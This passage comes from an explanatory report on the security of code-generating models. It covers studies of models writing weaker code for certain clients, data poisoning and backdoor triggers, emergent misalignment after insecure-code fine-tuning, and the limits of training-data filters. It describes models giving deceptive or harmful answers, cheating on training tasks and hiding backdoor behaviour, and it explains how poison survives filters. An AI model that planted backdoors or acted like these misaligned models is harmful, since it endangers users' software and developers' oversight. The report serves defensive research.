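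CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt did not describe a client, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That comparison is weak evidence on its own. Each client description had only 250 answers, and if the baseline did too, one or two of the 120 client descriptions would show a rise this large by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the software.

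In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen described its May 2026 comparison of four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 percent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

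These figures are hard to compare with Hirundo's. A vulnerability score can rise because of extra flaws that no attacker could use, whereas Hirundo counted only applications that it had broken into. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. If a model refuses more often for one client than for another, comparing the remaining code may not be fair. Booz Allen, which works for the US government, also uses the study to argue for a ban on Chinese models in government software.

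### What might cause the gaps?

Luria argues that Hirundo has proved that the weakness is in the model's weights. That is probably correct, since Hirundo ran the model itself and no outside service could have altered the code depending on who the client was. But it does not explain how the weakness got there. The weights would differ from those of an unbiased model whether someone had sabotaged the training, the data were skewed, or another part of the training had an unintended effect.

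Someone may have *deliberately trained* the model to write weaker code for certain clients, either the developer or an outsider who poisoned data that the developer collected. None of the three companies claims proof of this, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely. The effect is also unreliable. More than half of the applications for the Chinese contractor were exploitable too, so a saboteur would have gained only about 11 extra vulnerable applications in 100, though that might be enough for a saboteur who wanted to avoid suspicion.

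*Bias in the data* could produce similar gaps without sabotage. Suppose that much of the public code that mentions a particular minority comes from small volunteer websites with poor security. A model that predicts this code well will learn to associate the minority with insecure code. Models from other countries should then show similar gaps if they trained on the same public code. But Booz Allen's American model became more secure in the test that made Qwen3-Coder less secure. A single American model is not much evidence, though, and its developer may have used quite different data.

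CrowdStrike prefers a third explanation, that the insecure code is a *side effect of political training*. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". If a developer trained a model to treat certain groups as bad, the model might give generally bad responses to prompts that mention them, including insecure code. Researchers have seen similar side effects after other kinds of narrow training. Hirundo's repair fits this explanation, since all three gaps were no longer significant after the company trained the model to unlearn its political alignment.

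Other results fit this explanation less well. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests in Booz Allen's tests, yet its code was no worse for a US agency, so political training does not always make code worse for US users. Hirundo's repaired model still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client in one of the additional comparisons. The repair may also have changed more than the model's politics. Hirundo could check this by making the model unlearn an unrelated subject and seeing whether the gaps also close.

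Part of the effect may come from the length of the programs rather than from politics. A model told to write for a defence contractor might attempt a more elaborate program than it would for a football club, and a small model will make more mistakes in a longer program. This could explain some of the difference between the contractor and the neutral client, particularly when the prompt also asks for security features. It can't easily explain the gap between the American and Chinese contractors.

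The developer could test the main explanations with checkpoints from each stage of training.

| Explanation | When the gap should appear | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate training | After the model trains on the planted examples, at whatever stage that happens | Training examples that pair certain clients with weaker code |
| Bias in the data | During pretraining | Weaker code around the same names in the original sources, and similar gaps in other models that trained on them |
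| Side effect of political training | After the political training | A smaller gap if the developer repeats the training without that stage |

Outsiders can do part of this if the developer has published a checkpoint from before post-training. They can also train a smaller model on political material that contains no code and test whether it then writes less secure programs for certain clients. If it did, the side effect would be plausible, but the experiment could not show that it had happened at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

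### The problem of proving intent

Even finding harmful training examples would not necessarily prove intent. Examples of insecure code for American clients might come from a saboteur at the company, a contractor, or a stranger whose files the company collected by accident. An earlier model might also have generated them, if it already had the bias and the developer used its answers as training data. To tell these sources apart, an investigator would need records of who added the examples, when, and on whose instructions.

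Most investigators have only the finished model, and its outputs are poor evidence of whether someone caused its flaws on purpose. If a saboteur chose common mistakes and trained the model to make them only some of the time, the pattern could look just like an unintended bias. Investigators can also easily suspect sabotage where there is none, because anyone who tests enough client names on enough tasks will find some that seem to get worse code.

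Companies can take precautions without knowing whether a model's flaws are deliberate. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that their security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That warning applies whether or not the differences are intended. As CrowdStrike recommends, a company can test a model using prompts that include the company's name and the kind of work it does, even if it doesn't know why the code gets worse. An accusation of sabotage needs much more evidence, and none of the three studies provides it.

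## Why are the effects of poisoned data hard to predict?

Reading a poisoned file does not reveal what a model will learn from it. The model may ignore the file, learn exactly what the attacker intended, or learn something much broader. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

Someone who had read all 200 of the prankster's lighthouse files still couldn't predict whether a model would learn the prank or when it would appear. Every file mentions a lighthouse, but the files may also mention the sea or have unusually long comments, and the model might treat any of these as the trigger. The reader also couldn't predict how far the behaviour would spread. The model could learn to name loop counters "marmalade", to give every variable a silly name, or to treat all programming requests as a joke. All these rules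 fit the 200 files, so reading them isn't enough to predict which one the model will learn.

### Why reading the file is not enough

Every text in the training data adjusts the same weights. In the simplest kind of training, a step that lowers the loss on a text x changes the weights θ as follows:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(x, θ)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that measures how steeply the loss on x rises as that weight increases. The same step also changes the loss on every other text. For a text y, the change is approximately

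−η ∇L(x, θ) · ∇L(y, θ)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on x makes the model more likely to write y, even if the two texts have no words in common.

In a toy model with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the gradients might be (3, 1) for x and (2, −1) for y. Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so a training step on x lowers the loss on y by 0.05. With different weights, the same two texts might have the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, −1). The dot product is then −4, and the loss on y rises by 0.04. A real model's weights depend on all the data used to train it so far and on the order of that data, and later training changes them again. The same poison can therefore have different effects in models of different sizes or at different stages of training.

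Chance also affects how well an attack works. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned small classifiers meant to recognise prompt injection. With 10 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the attack almost never worked, and with 25 it always did. For amounts in between, Lelle trained three classifiers each, varying only random choices such as the order of the examples. With 22 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 69 percent, lower than the 79 percent with 21, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 22 percentage points.

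Training examples can also do harm even when they look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples chosen by their gradients. The model then obeyed harmful requests more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions.

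Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20 percent whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers and trained a small Qwen model on the rest. One type of attack on the model's safety training then succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent after training on the full dataset. When a language model read the examples and chose the least safe 20 percent for removal, the attack succeeded 47.3 percent of the time, almost no improvement over the full dataset.

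### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named the best-known effect of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment*. They call a model misaligned if it gives harmful or deceptive answers, or says it wants to harm people. They call the misalignment "emergent" because the training data contained only programming tasks.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers found by accident that training a model on insecure code can change its answers on other subjects. They wanted to know whether a model could describe its own habits, so they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security weakness. No request asked for insecure code, and no answer warned about it. After a fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, the researchers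 asked it about other subjects. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humans or that a user poison her husband.

The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release on the journal version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

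The 20 percent comes from only eight questions, which the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On a larger set of 48 questions, the rate was 5.9 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers fixed the larger set in advance, so it better indicates how widespread the misalignment was. The effect also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was misaligned only when a question asked for code. Among the open models, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) names Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the most affected.

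*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley and colleagues also trained models. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other, the educational version, kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither seemed to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can explain the educational answers without assuming bad intentions, whereas the original answers look like sabotage. The harmful and educational datasets contained the same code, so someone who inspected only the code could not have told them apart.

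In another version, the models learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. They then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

### Replications in other models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. This comparison separates the effect of insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

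GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B gave significantly worse answers in both of two training runs on insecure code. Three others did so in only one run. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. But all 12 models, including those less affected by insecure code, gave significantly worse answers after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice. That is less surprising, because medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harming people.

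When Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints saved throughout training, they found that the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task after 8 of 40 steps and was not yet measurably misaligned. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the last safe checkpoint had learned an average of 93 percent of the task. They conclude that developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early.

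Stopping training early would help a developer who is already testing for misalignment, but someone who doesn't know that the data are bad has no reason to stop at step 8. Even then, the code would still be insecure. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

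Every fine-tuning example in these experiments contained insecure code, but a real attacker's files would usually be mixed with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions.

The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as Python code. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Some misalignment remained at 5 percent insecure code. Misalignment did not always rise with the share of insecure code. On some questions, it peaked at a medium share and then fell, even though the researchers had trained six models at several of the shares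 to rule out chance.

The condition that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

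Further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations was far more effective, reducing GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the code-formatted questions to 0.41 percent, which was still several times the rate on the standard questions.

The educational version also had a hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the prompt imitated the educational requests. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open models in which training on the educational version made models significantly more misaligned than the original model. The context of the insecure code matters, but a good reason for the code doesn't always prevent misalignment.

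These results are more worrying for code models than for general chatbots. Programming requests resemble code in the training data, so if a model learned bad behaviour from that code, its normal work could trigger it. A developer who tests the model mainly in conversation could miss the problem. Dubiński and colleagues cite a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks and became misaligned as a result. Safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

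### When neither the trigger nor the behaviour is in the data

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer is harmless on its own, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Every question asked for an unusual answer format, and the researchers mixed these examples with about 3,000 ordinary ones. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture normally behaved well and identified itself as ChatGPT. When a question asked for the unusual format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

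A filter that examined the 90 answers one at a time would probably have accepted all of them. But the model combined them with what it knew from pretraining and acquired opinions that appeared in none of the examples.

The format that served as the trigger was at least visible in the training data. In an *inductive backdoor*, the model works out both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, and neither appears in the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in the first film but a protector in the later ones. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those it had been trained on.

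Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the Hitler persona by adding an instruction to every training example. The instruction asked the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which would explain the strange answers. This worked in nine of ten training runs when the user gave no such instruction later. But repeating the instruction after training made the models identify themselves as Hitler nearly 100 percent of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. With some harmless instructions about role-playing, how often the models identified themselves as Hitler ranged from 0 to 90 percent between training runs that differed only by chance.

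### Why misalignment spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains *personas*, or patterns of behaviour it learned from descriptions of different kinds of people and characters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The pretraining texts that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. If a villain is more likely than a careful engineer to hide a weakness in software, training on code with hidden weaknesses could strengthen the model's villainous persona.

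Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether persona features can cause misalignment in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting such features returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but a developer can't tell from it which new dataset will strengthen them.

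The general change may also be easier to learn than the specific one. A model could learn to write insecure code but behave well otherwise, or it could learn to behave badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites earlier research that found the general solution easier to reach and more stable.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that misalignment is neither a complete change of persona nor especially mysterious. Before fine-tuning each model, they recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, on each training example and calculated the average. They then measured how far the model's activity on a new question was from that average. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance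 and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

This is the best evidence that the spread can be forecast. But Li and colleagues sorted their questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which hides much of the variation between individual questions. They also report each result for the layer of the model with the best correlation, which nobody could identify before seeing the answers, though most other layers showed the same trend.

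The format of the training data mattered as well as its meaning. Changing only the format of the examples, such as from requests for medical advice to programming tasks, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. The effects of small changes to a question were harder to explain. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average. Distance did not reliably predict these differences. A more detailed measure predicted them better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75 for random tokens and rewordings, but it used scores from the fine-tuned model, so it could not have served as a warning before training.

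Comparing gradients can show a link between insecure code and harmful answers, but it also has limited use for forecasting because it requires harmful answers from a model that is already misaligned. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones with those of harmful answers from the misaligned models. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one was closer to the harmful answers 60.4 percent of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5 percent for a Mistral model. Chance would give 50 percent.

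### Backdoors that respond to the wrong trigger

An attacker who plants a backdoor also can't be sure what will set it off. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers trained 61 versions of CodeGen's 350-million-parameter model, which Aghakhani and colleagues had also attacked. Some triggers were comments in the code, and others were structural changes, such as a renamed variable or an added statement with no effect.

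The researchers trained five models, each on a different structural trigger at a poison rate of 5 percent, and then tested every model with all five triggers. Three models produced a payload in 42 to 55 percent of tests with triggers they had never seen, compared with 45 to 63 percent with their own, so they barely distinguished between triggers. A fourth responded to unseen triggers 35 to 55 percent of the time. The fifth rarely responded to any trigger in this test, including its own.

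The researchers conclude that the models had learned to produce the payload whenever code looked unusual. Part of the effect may be even less specific, since a model trained on all five structural triggers at the same poison rate produced a payload for 17.5 percent of clean inputs, which contained no trigger. The results come from a single small model, mostly with one training run per setting.

Backdoors triggered by comments were much more precise. A model trained on three such backdoors produced the right payload 89.3 percent of the time and another trigger's payload only 0.33 percent of the time. But models trained on a single comment trigger also responded to an ordinary English paraphrase of it in 14.5 to 22 percent of tests.

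In Lelle's experiment, the trigger was a citation of one document from a series of technical standards. A poisoned Qwen model responded to citations of other documents in that series 96 percent of the time, but to similar citations from other series only 17 percent of the time. A Llama model trained on the same poison instead picked up the trigger's first word, an ordinary one, and responded to 90 percent of phrases that began with it. Both models could respond to the original trigger almost every time, so testing only that trigger would not have revealed the difference.

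### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even a model trained on clean data can develop something like a backdoor, which researchers call a natural backdoor. For example, if most functions in a training set that contain a variable called `tmp` happen to be defective, a defect detector may learn to flag any function with that variable, whether or not it is defective.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched six code models, including CodeBERT, StarCoder and GPT-3.5, for natural backdoors, which are short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a particular answer. Natural backdoors were common across 44 combinations of model, task and intended answer, though they worked less well than planted ones. They could also carry over to other models that used the same fine-tuning data or architecture, or that had learned from the affected model's answers.

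The researchers identified biased data as one cause and found that the training procedure made little difference. This kind of search can also find odd inputs that cause errors for other reasons. Chen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ from these inputs because natural backdoors reflect real patterns in the training data. If they are right, a poisoned file's effect also depends on associations the model has learned from the clean data.

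### What can be forecast, and by whom?

An attacker who trains and publishes a checkpoint can predict the effects better than other attackers can, because they can discard failed attempts. The planted behaviour can then be reliable, as it was in most of Tran and colleagues' models. The attacker can estimate how often the payload appears with the intended trigger and in ordinary use, but they can't test every other input that might set it off, and they don't control any further training by others.

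An attacker who only contributes data has to rely on results from other people's models, some of which are regular enough to be useful. With clearly enough poison, a model is very likely to learn a simple payload with a distinctive trigger, such as Souly and colleagues' gibberish. But the attacker can't infer from this how much poison a harder payload, such as Hu and colleagues' harmful command, needs. Near the threshold, the outcome can depend on the order of the examples. Unexpected effects can also expose the attacker, since a model that praises Nazis or inserts a payload into clean code will soon attract attention.

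The developer has the data and the checkpoints, so it can train one model with a suspicious dataset and another without it to see whether the dataset causes any behaviour it thinks to test for. How far each test question is from the training data could help the developer decide which to try first. A trial on a small model may be falsely reassuring, because emergent misalignment was more common in large ones. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular dataset can't make this comparison and would have to guess the trigger.

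Users usually have only the finished model. They can measure how often it makes mistakes in their own work, which is useful while that work stays much the same. They can't infer from this how the model will behave in an unfamiliar repository, which may contain a trigger they have never tried, such as a variable name, comment or file format.

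## What can filtering the training data catch, and what does it miss?

Filters can remove known malware, near-identical copies and some obviously insecure code. They often miss poisoned code that looks ordinary, and a filter that works well against one attack may fail against another. When only a few hundred items in a huge dataset are poisoned, even a very accurate filter flags hundreds of clean items for each poisoned one.

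### What each kind of filter looks for

A filter needs something measurable that differs between poisoned and clean data. The prankster's lighthouse files give it very little to detect, because they contain no malware or insecure code and each is a different program. The repeated name "marmalade" is odd, but a filter would have to compare many files to detect the repetition.

Malware scanners search files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious programs. Blocklists flag known malicious web addresses. Both catch only threats that somebody has already found and reported.

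*Duplicate removal* looks for files that are nearly the same. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues estimated how many runs of five consecutive tokens two files had in common. If two files contain 1,000 different runs between them and share 700, their similarity is 0.7, and at that level the researchers kept only one of the files. This removes the extra copies when an attacker uploads the same file a thousand times, but it doesn't detect a poisoned passage in otherwise different documents. When Graf and colleagues added duplicate removal to their test of poisoned web comments, just as many comments survived.

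*Static analysis* checks code without running it, using rules that describe known mistakes. It can find the weak encryption setting in Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files, but it also flags the same setting in an honest programmer's code. Removing all the flagged code makes the training data safer but doesn't show whether anyone attacked it. The method fails when the poisoned files contain no working insecure code, as in TrojanPuzzle, or when the attacker disguises the code, as in CodeBreaker.

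A *language model* can review the code and comments together and recognise weaknesses that no rule describes, including some that an attacker has disguised. But it can only catch poisoned data that contains something suspicious, which is why guardrail models missed most of Boisvert and colleagues' directly poisoned agent records. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poison which gave general chat models a hidden preference survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including review by a language model that knew how the attack worked.

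*Statistical methods* examine how a model trained on the suspect dataset responds to each example. The developer records the model's internal activity on each example x as a list of numbers, R(x). A model that has learned a backdoor may process poisoned examples differently from clean ones, because it relies on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the code.

One such method, *spectral signatures*, subtracts the average list R̄ from every R(x) and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

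τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

An example 3 units from the average along v scores 9, and one 0.5 units away scores 0.25. The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores. Versions for code often use ten or more directions. *Activation clustering* starts from similar lists, reduces each to a few numbers and sorts the examples into two groups, in the hope that one group will contain the poison.

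### What developers screen for in practice

Developers mostly filter code for quality, privacy and licensing. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes modern pipelines as combining filtering, duplicate removal, redaction of personal data and licence checks. None of these steps is specifically meant to find backdoors.

Lozhkov and colleagues scanned The Stack v2, a large dataset, for viruses using ClamAV and extra signatures from another publisher, leaving out those with a high risk of false alarms. The scan covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and bug discussions, but not documentation, Stack Overflow or Wikipedia. Scanning those too would probably have done little against backdoors, because a virus scanner has nothing to recognise in ordinary prose, which Hu and colleagues used for their most effective poison.

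Other steps removed benchmark questions and answers, passwords and personal details, and the files of authors who had opted out. Lozhkov and colleagues also kept only approved or merged pull requests, and at most 100 from any repository that had more than 1,000. They set this limit for variety, and it also restricts how much a single repository can contribute.

This family of datasets did not include malware scanning at first. *The Stack* (2022), which describes the first version, listed removing malicious code as future work. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) also reports a ClamAV scan. Older datasets remain in use. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one derived from the first Stack, with malicious code excluded. A new model can therefore depend on filtering that someone else did years earlier.

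Filtering misses even some known vulnerabilities. *Cracks in The Stack* compared files in The Stack v2 with later versions of the same files across nearly all public repositories. In the smaller, more heavily filtered version of the dataset, it found 19,944 files that had since been changed in updates mentioning known vulnerabilities, 6,947 different ones in all. Some of these files may have been harmless, because an update that fixes a vulnerability can also change unrelated files. This check helps find honest mistakes that people later correct, but an attacker has no reason to publish a correction.

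### A test on poison without triggers

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) compared static analysis, spectral signatures and activation clustering. The training set had 1,200 pairs, each with a task description and Python code that performed the task. The poisoned pairs had insecure code but kept the original descriptions, so there was no trigger phrase to detect.

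The static analyser was Semgrep, which matches patterns directly in the text and can therefore handle short fragments of code.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 91 | – |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 | 30% |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 | 54% |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 | 80% |

Semgrep's recall, the share of poisoned examples it flagged, hardly changed, from 58 percent at the lowest poison rate to 62 percent at the highest. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose mainly because there was more poison to find. The share of clean examples it flagged also fell, from 7.6 to 4.0 percent. Poisoned code probably replaced safe code for security-related tasks, and Semgrep may be especially likely to flag that safe code by mistake. If so, the 80 percent precision reflects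 the conditions of the test more than how Semgrep would perform on a real dataset with very little poison.

Improta combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either is low. Semgrep's best score was 0.70, compared with 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.34 for spectral signatures. All three scored best at the 20 percent poison rate. At 5 percent, spectral signatures scored at most 0.19, with a recall of 28 percent and a precision of 14 percent. Activation clustering was also unstable. On clean data, one version flagged about 1 percent of the examples and another flagged 61 percent.

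The statistical methods might do better on other models. Improta tested three small ones, including CodeBERT and a 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5+. He measured how closely their code matched the reference answers, but not how often it was insecure. If a model had hardly learned the poison, its internal activity would contain little trace of it. Semgrep doesn't have this problem because it doesn't need a trained model.

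Static analysis did worse in *Train in Vain* (2026), which tested poison designed to discourage people from training on a code dataset without permission. CodeQL flagged 4.3 percent of both the clean and the poisoned programs, all under the same rule. The poison was not meant to create vulnerabilities, so a vulnerability scanner had little to find. The researchers also trained a CodeBERT classifier on 100,000 labelled examples, half of them poisoned, but found no setting that caught more poison without flagging far too much clean code. They conclude only that this classifier had not learned to recognise such poison, not that it is undetectable in principle.

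### The settings of a spectral filter

Spectral signatures work better in some tests with triggers, but the results depend heavily on the settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tried 28 combinations of settings against nine attacks that had always succeeded without a defence. The researchers deleted the suspicious examples, retrained the model on the rest and measured the attack success rate again.

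The table compares the usual settings with the best ones for each attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate after filtering, in percent.

| Trigger | 1% poison rate, usual / best | 5% poison rate, usual / best | 10% poison rate, usual / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 / 0 | 98 / 28 | 100 / 42 |
| Varied at random | 0 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 99 |
| Adapted to each program | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 14 |

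The paper describes the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although its results show a lower attack success rate in only five. The best settings come from trying all 28 combinations and checking each against the known attack. A real defender does not know the trigger or the payload, so could not make this comparison.

At a 1 percent poison rate, the usual settings stopped all three attacks. But on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, two of the three still succeeded 100 percent of the time with the same settings and poison rate. Settings chosen for a known poison rate reduced the success rate of one of these two attacks to 50 percent but had no effect on the other.

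The filter also deletes a lot of clean data. If 1 percent of the examples are poisoned and the developer deletes 15 percent, at least 14 of every 15 deleted examples are clean. In these experiments, the deletions hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

Catching more poison did not reliably make the model safer. Across all the settings, the rank correlation between recall and protection was 0.31, where 1 would mean that higher recall always gave better protection. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, but it did not fully predict the outcome either. At a 5 percent poison rate, about 0.2 percent of the remaining examples contained the fixed trigger, and the attack still worked 28 percent of the time. With the adapted trigger, 0.3 percent of the remaining examples were poisoned, but the attack never worked. The fixed trigger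 was presumably easier to learn.

### Unfamiliar triggers

A filter's recall on one kind of poison is a poor guide to its recall on another. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* studied triggers that are unusual but legitimate ways of writing ordinary code. Four detectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, caught an average of 18 percent of these poisoned examples on CodeT5 and 21 percent on StarCoder. For three older attacks, the averages ranged from 52 to 66 percent. Recall also varied widely between detectors. On StarCoder, activation clustering caught 48 percent of the new poison but flagged 26 percent of the clean examples, while two newer detectors caught less than 4 percent of the poison.

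People also had trouble detecting the new triggers. Twenty participants with computer science backgrounds worked in two groups, each deciding by majority vote which examples were poisoned. When the trigger was an added piece of useless code, the groups found 92 and 100 percent of the poisoned examples. With the new triggers, they found only 42 and 50 percent, and more than half of the examples they flagged were clean.

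The researchers also tried to destroy the triggers by rewriting the code before training. One method was to convert one feature of the code to a single style. Without this defence, the attack on a CodeBERT model succeeded 89 percent of the time at a 5 percent poison rate. The success rate fell to 7 percent when the defender standardised the feature that contained the trigger, but did not change when the defender standardised a different feature. It rose to 99 percent when the defender chose the attacker's own style as the standard. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could therefore strengthen the attack by accident.

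The other method was to have a language model rewrite every example. Ten models broke between 48 and 77 percent of the new triggers, compared with 78 to 100 percent of the older ones. Larger models were not consistently better. The experiment did not include retraining a model on the rewritten code, so it is unclear whether the surviving triggers would have been enough to create a backdoor. Rewriting a whole pretraining set would also be expensive.

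### Why rare poison is hard to find

Suppose that a dataset has 100 million items, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A filter has a recall of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, far better than any detector in Improta's test. It would flag

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned items

0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 clean items

Only about one flag in 400 would be correct. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The total number of flags couldn't be used to detect an attack either, because a clean dataset would also produce about 100,000, and that number would typically vary by about 300 in either direction by chance.

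The false alarms matter less if the developer deletes everything the filter flags. That would remove only 0.1 percent of the clean data and leave two or three poisoned items. Deletion is harder to justify with a less precise filter. If the filter had Semgrep's false positive rate on Improta's clean examples, the developer would lose 7.6 million clean items, though ordinary code may trigger fewer false alarms than those examples.

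The number left over depends on the number planted:

items left = items planted × (1 − recall)

| Items planted | Left at 60% recall | Left at 90% recall | Left at 99% recall | Left at 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 25,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 500,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

A filter may be useful even if it misses many of the poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed but 100 were too few, so a filter that caught 60 percent of the 250 might have stopped it. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left. Against a filter that caught 99 percent, the attacker would need to plant 25,000. Better filters therefore make the attack take more work, though they can't rule it out.

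This calculation assumes that each poisoned item has the same chance of being caught, whatever the attacker does. But items made in the same way may all be caught or all be missed, so a filter that catches 99 percent of older poison could miss nearly all of a new kind.

### Does the defender have the advantage?

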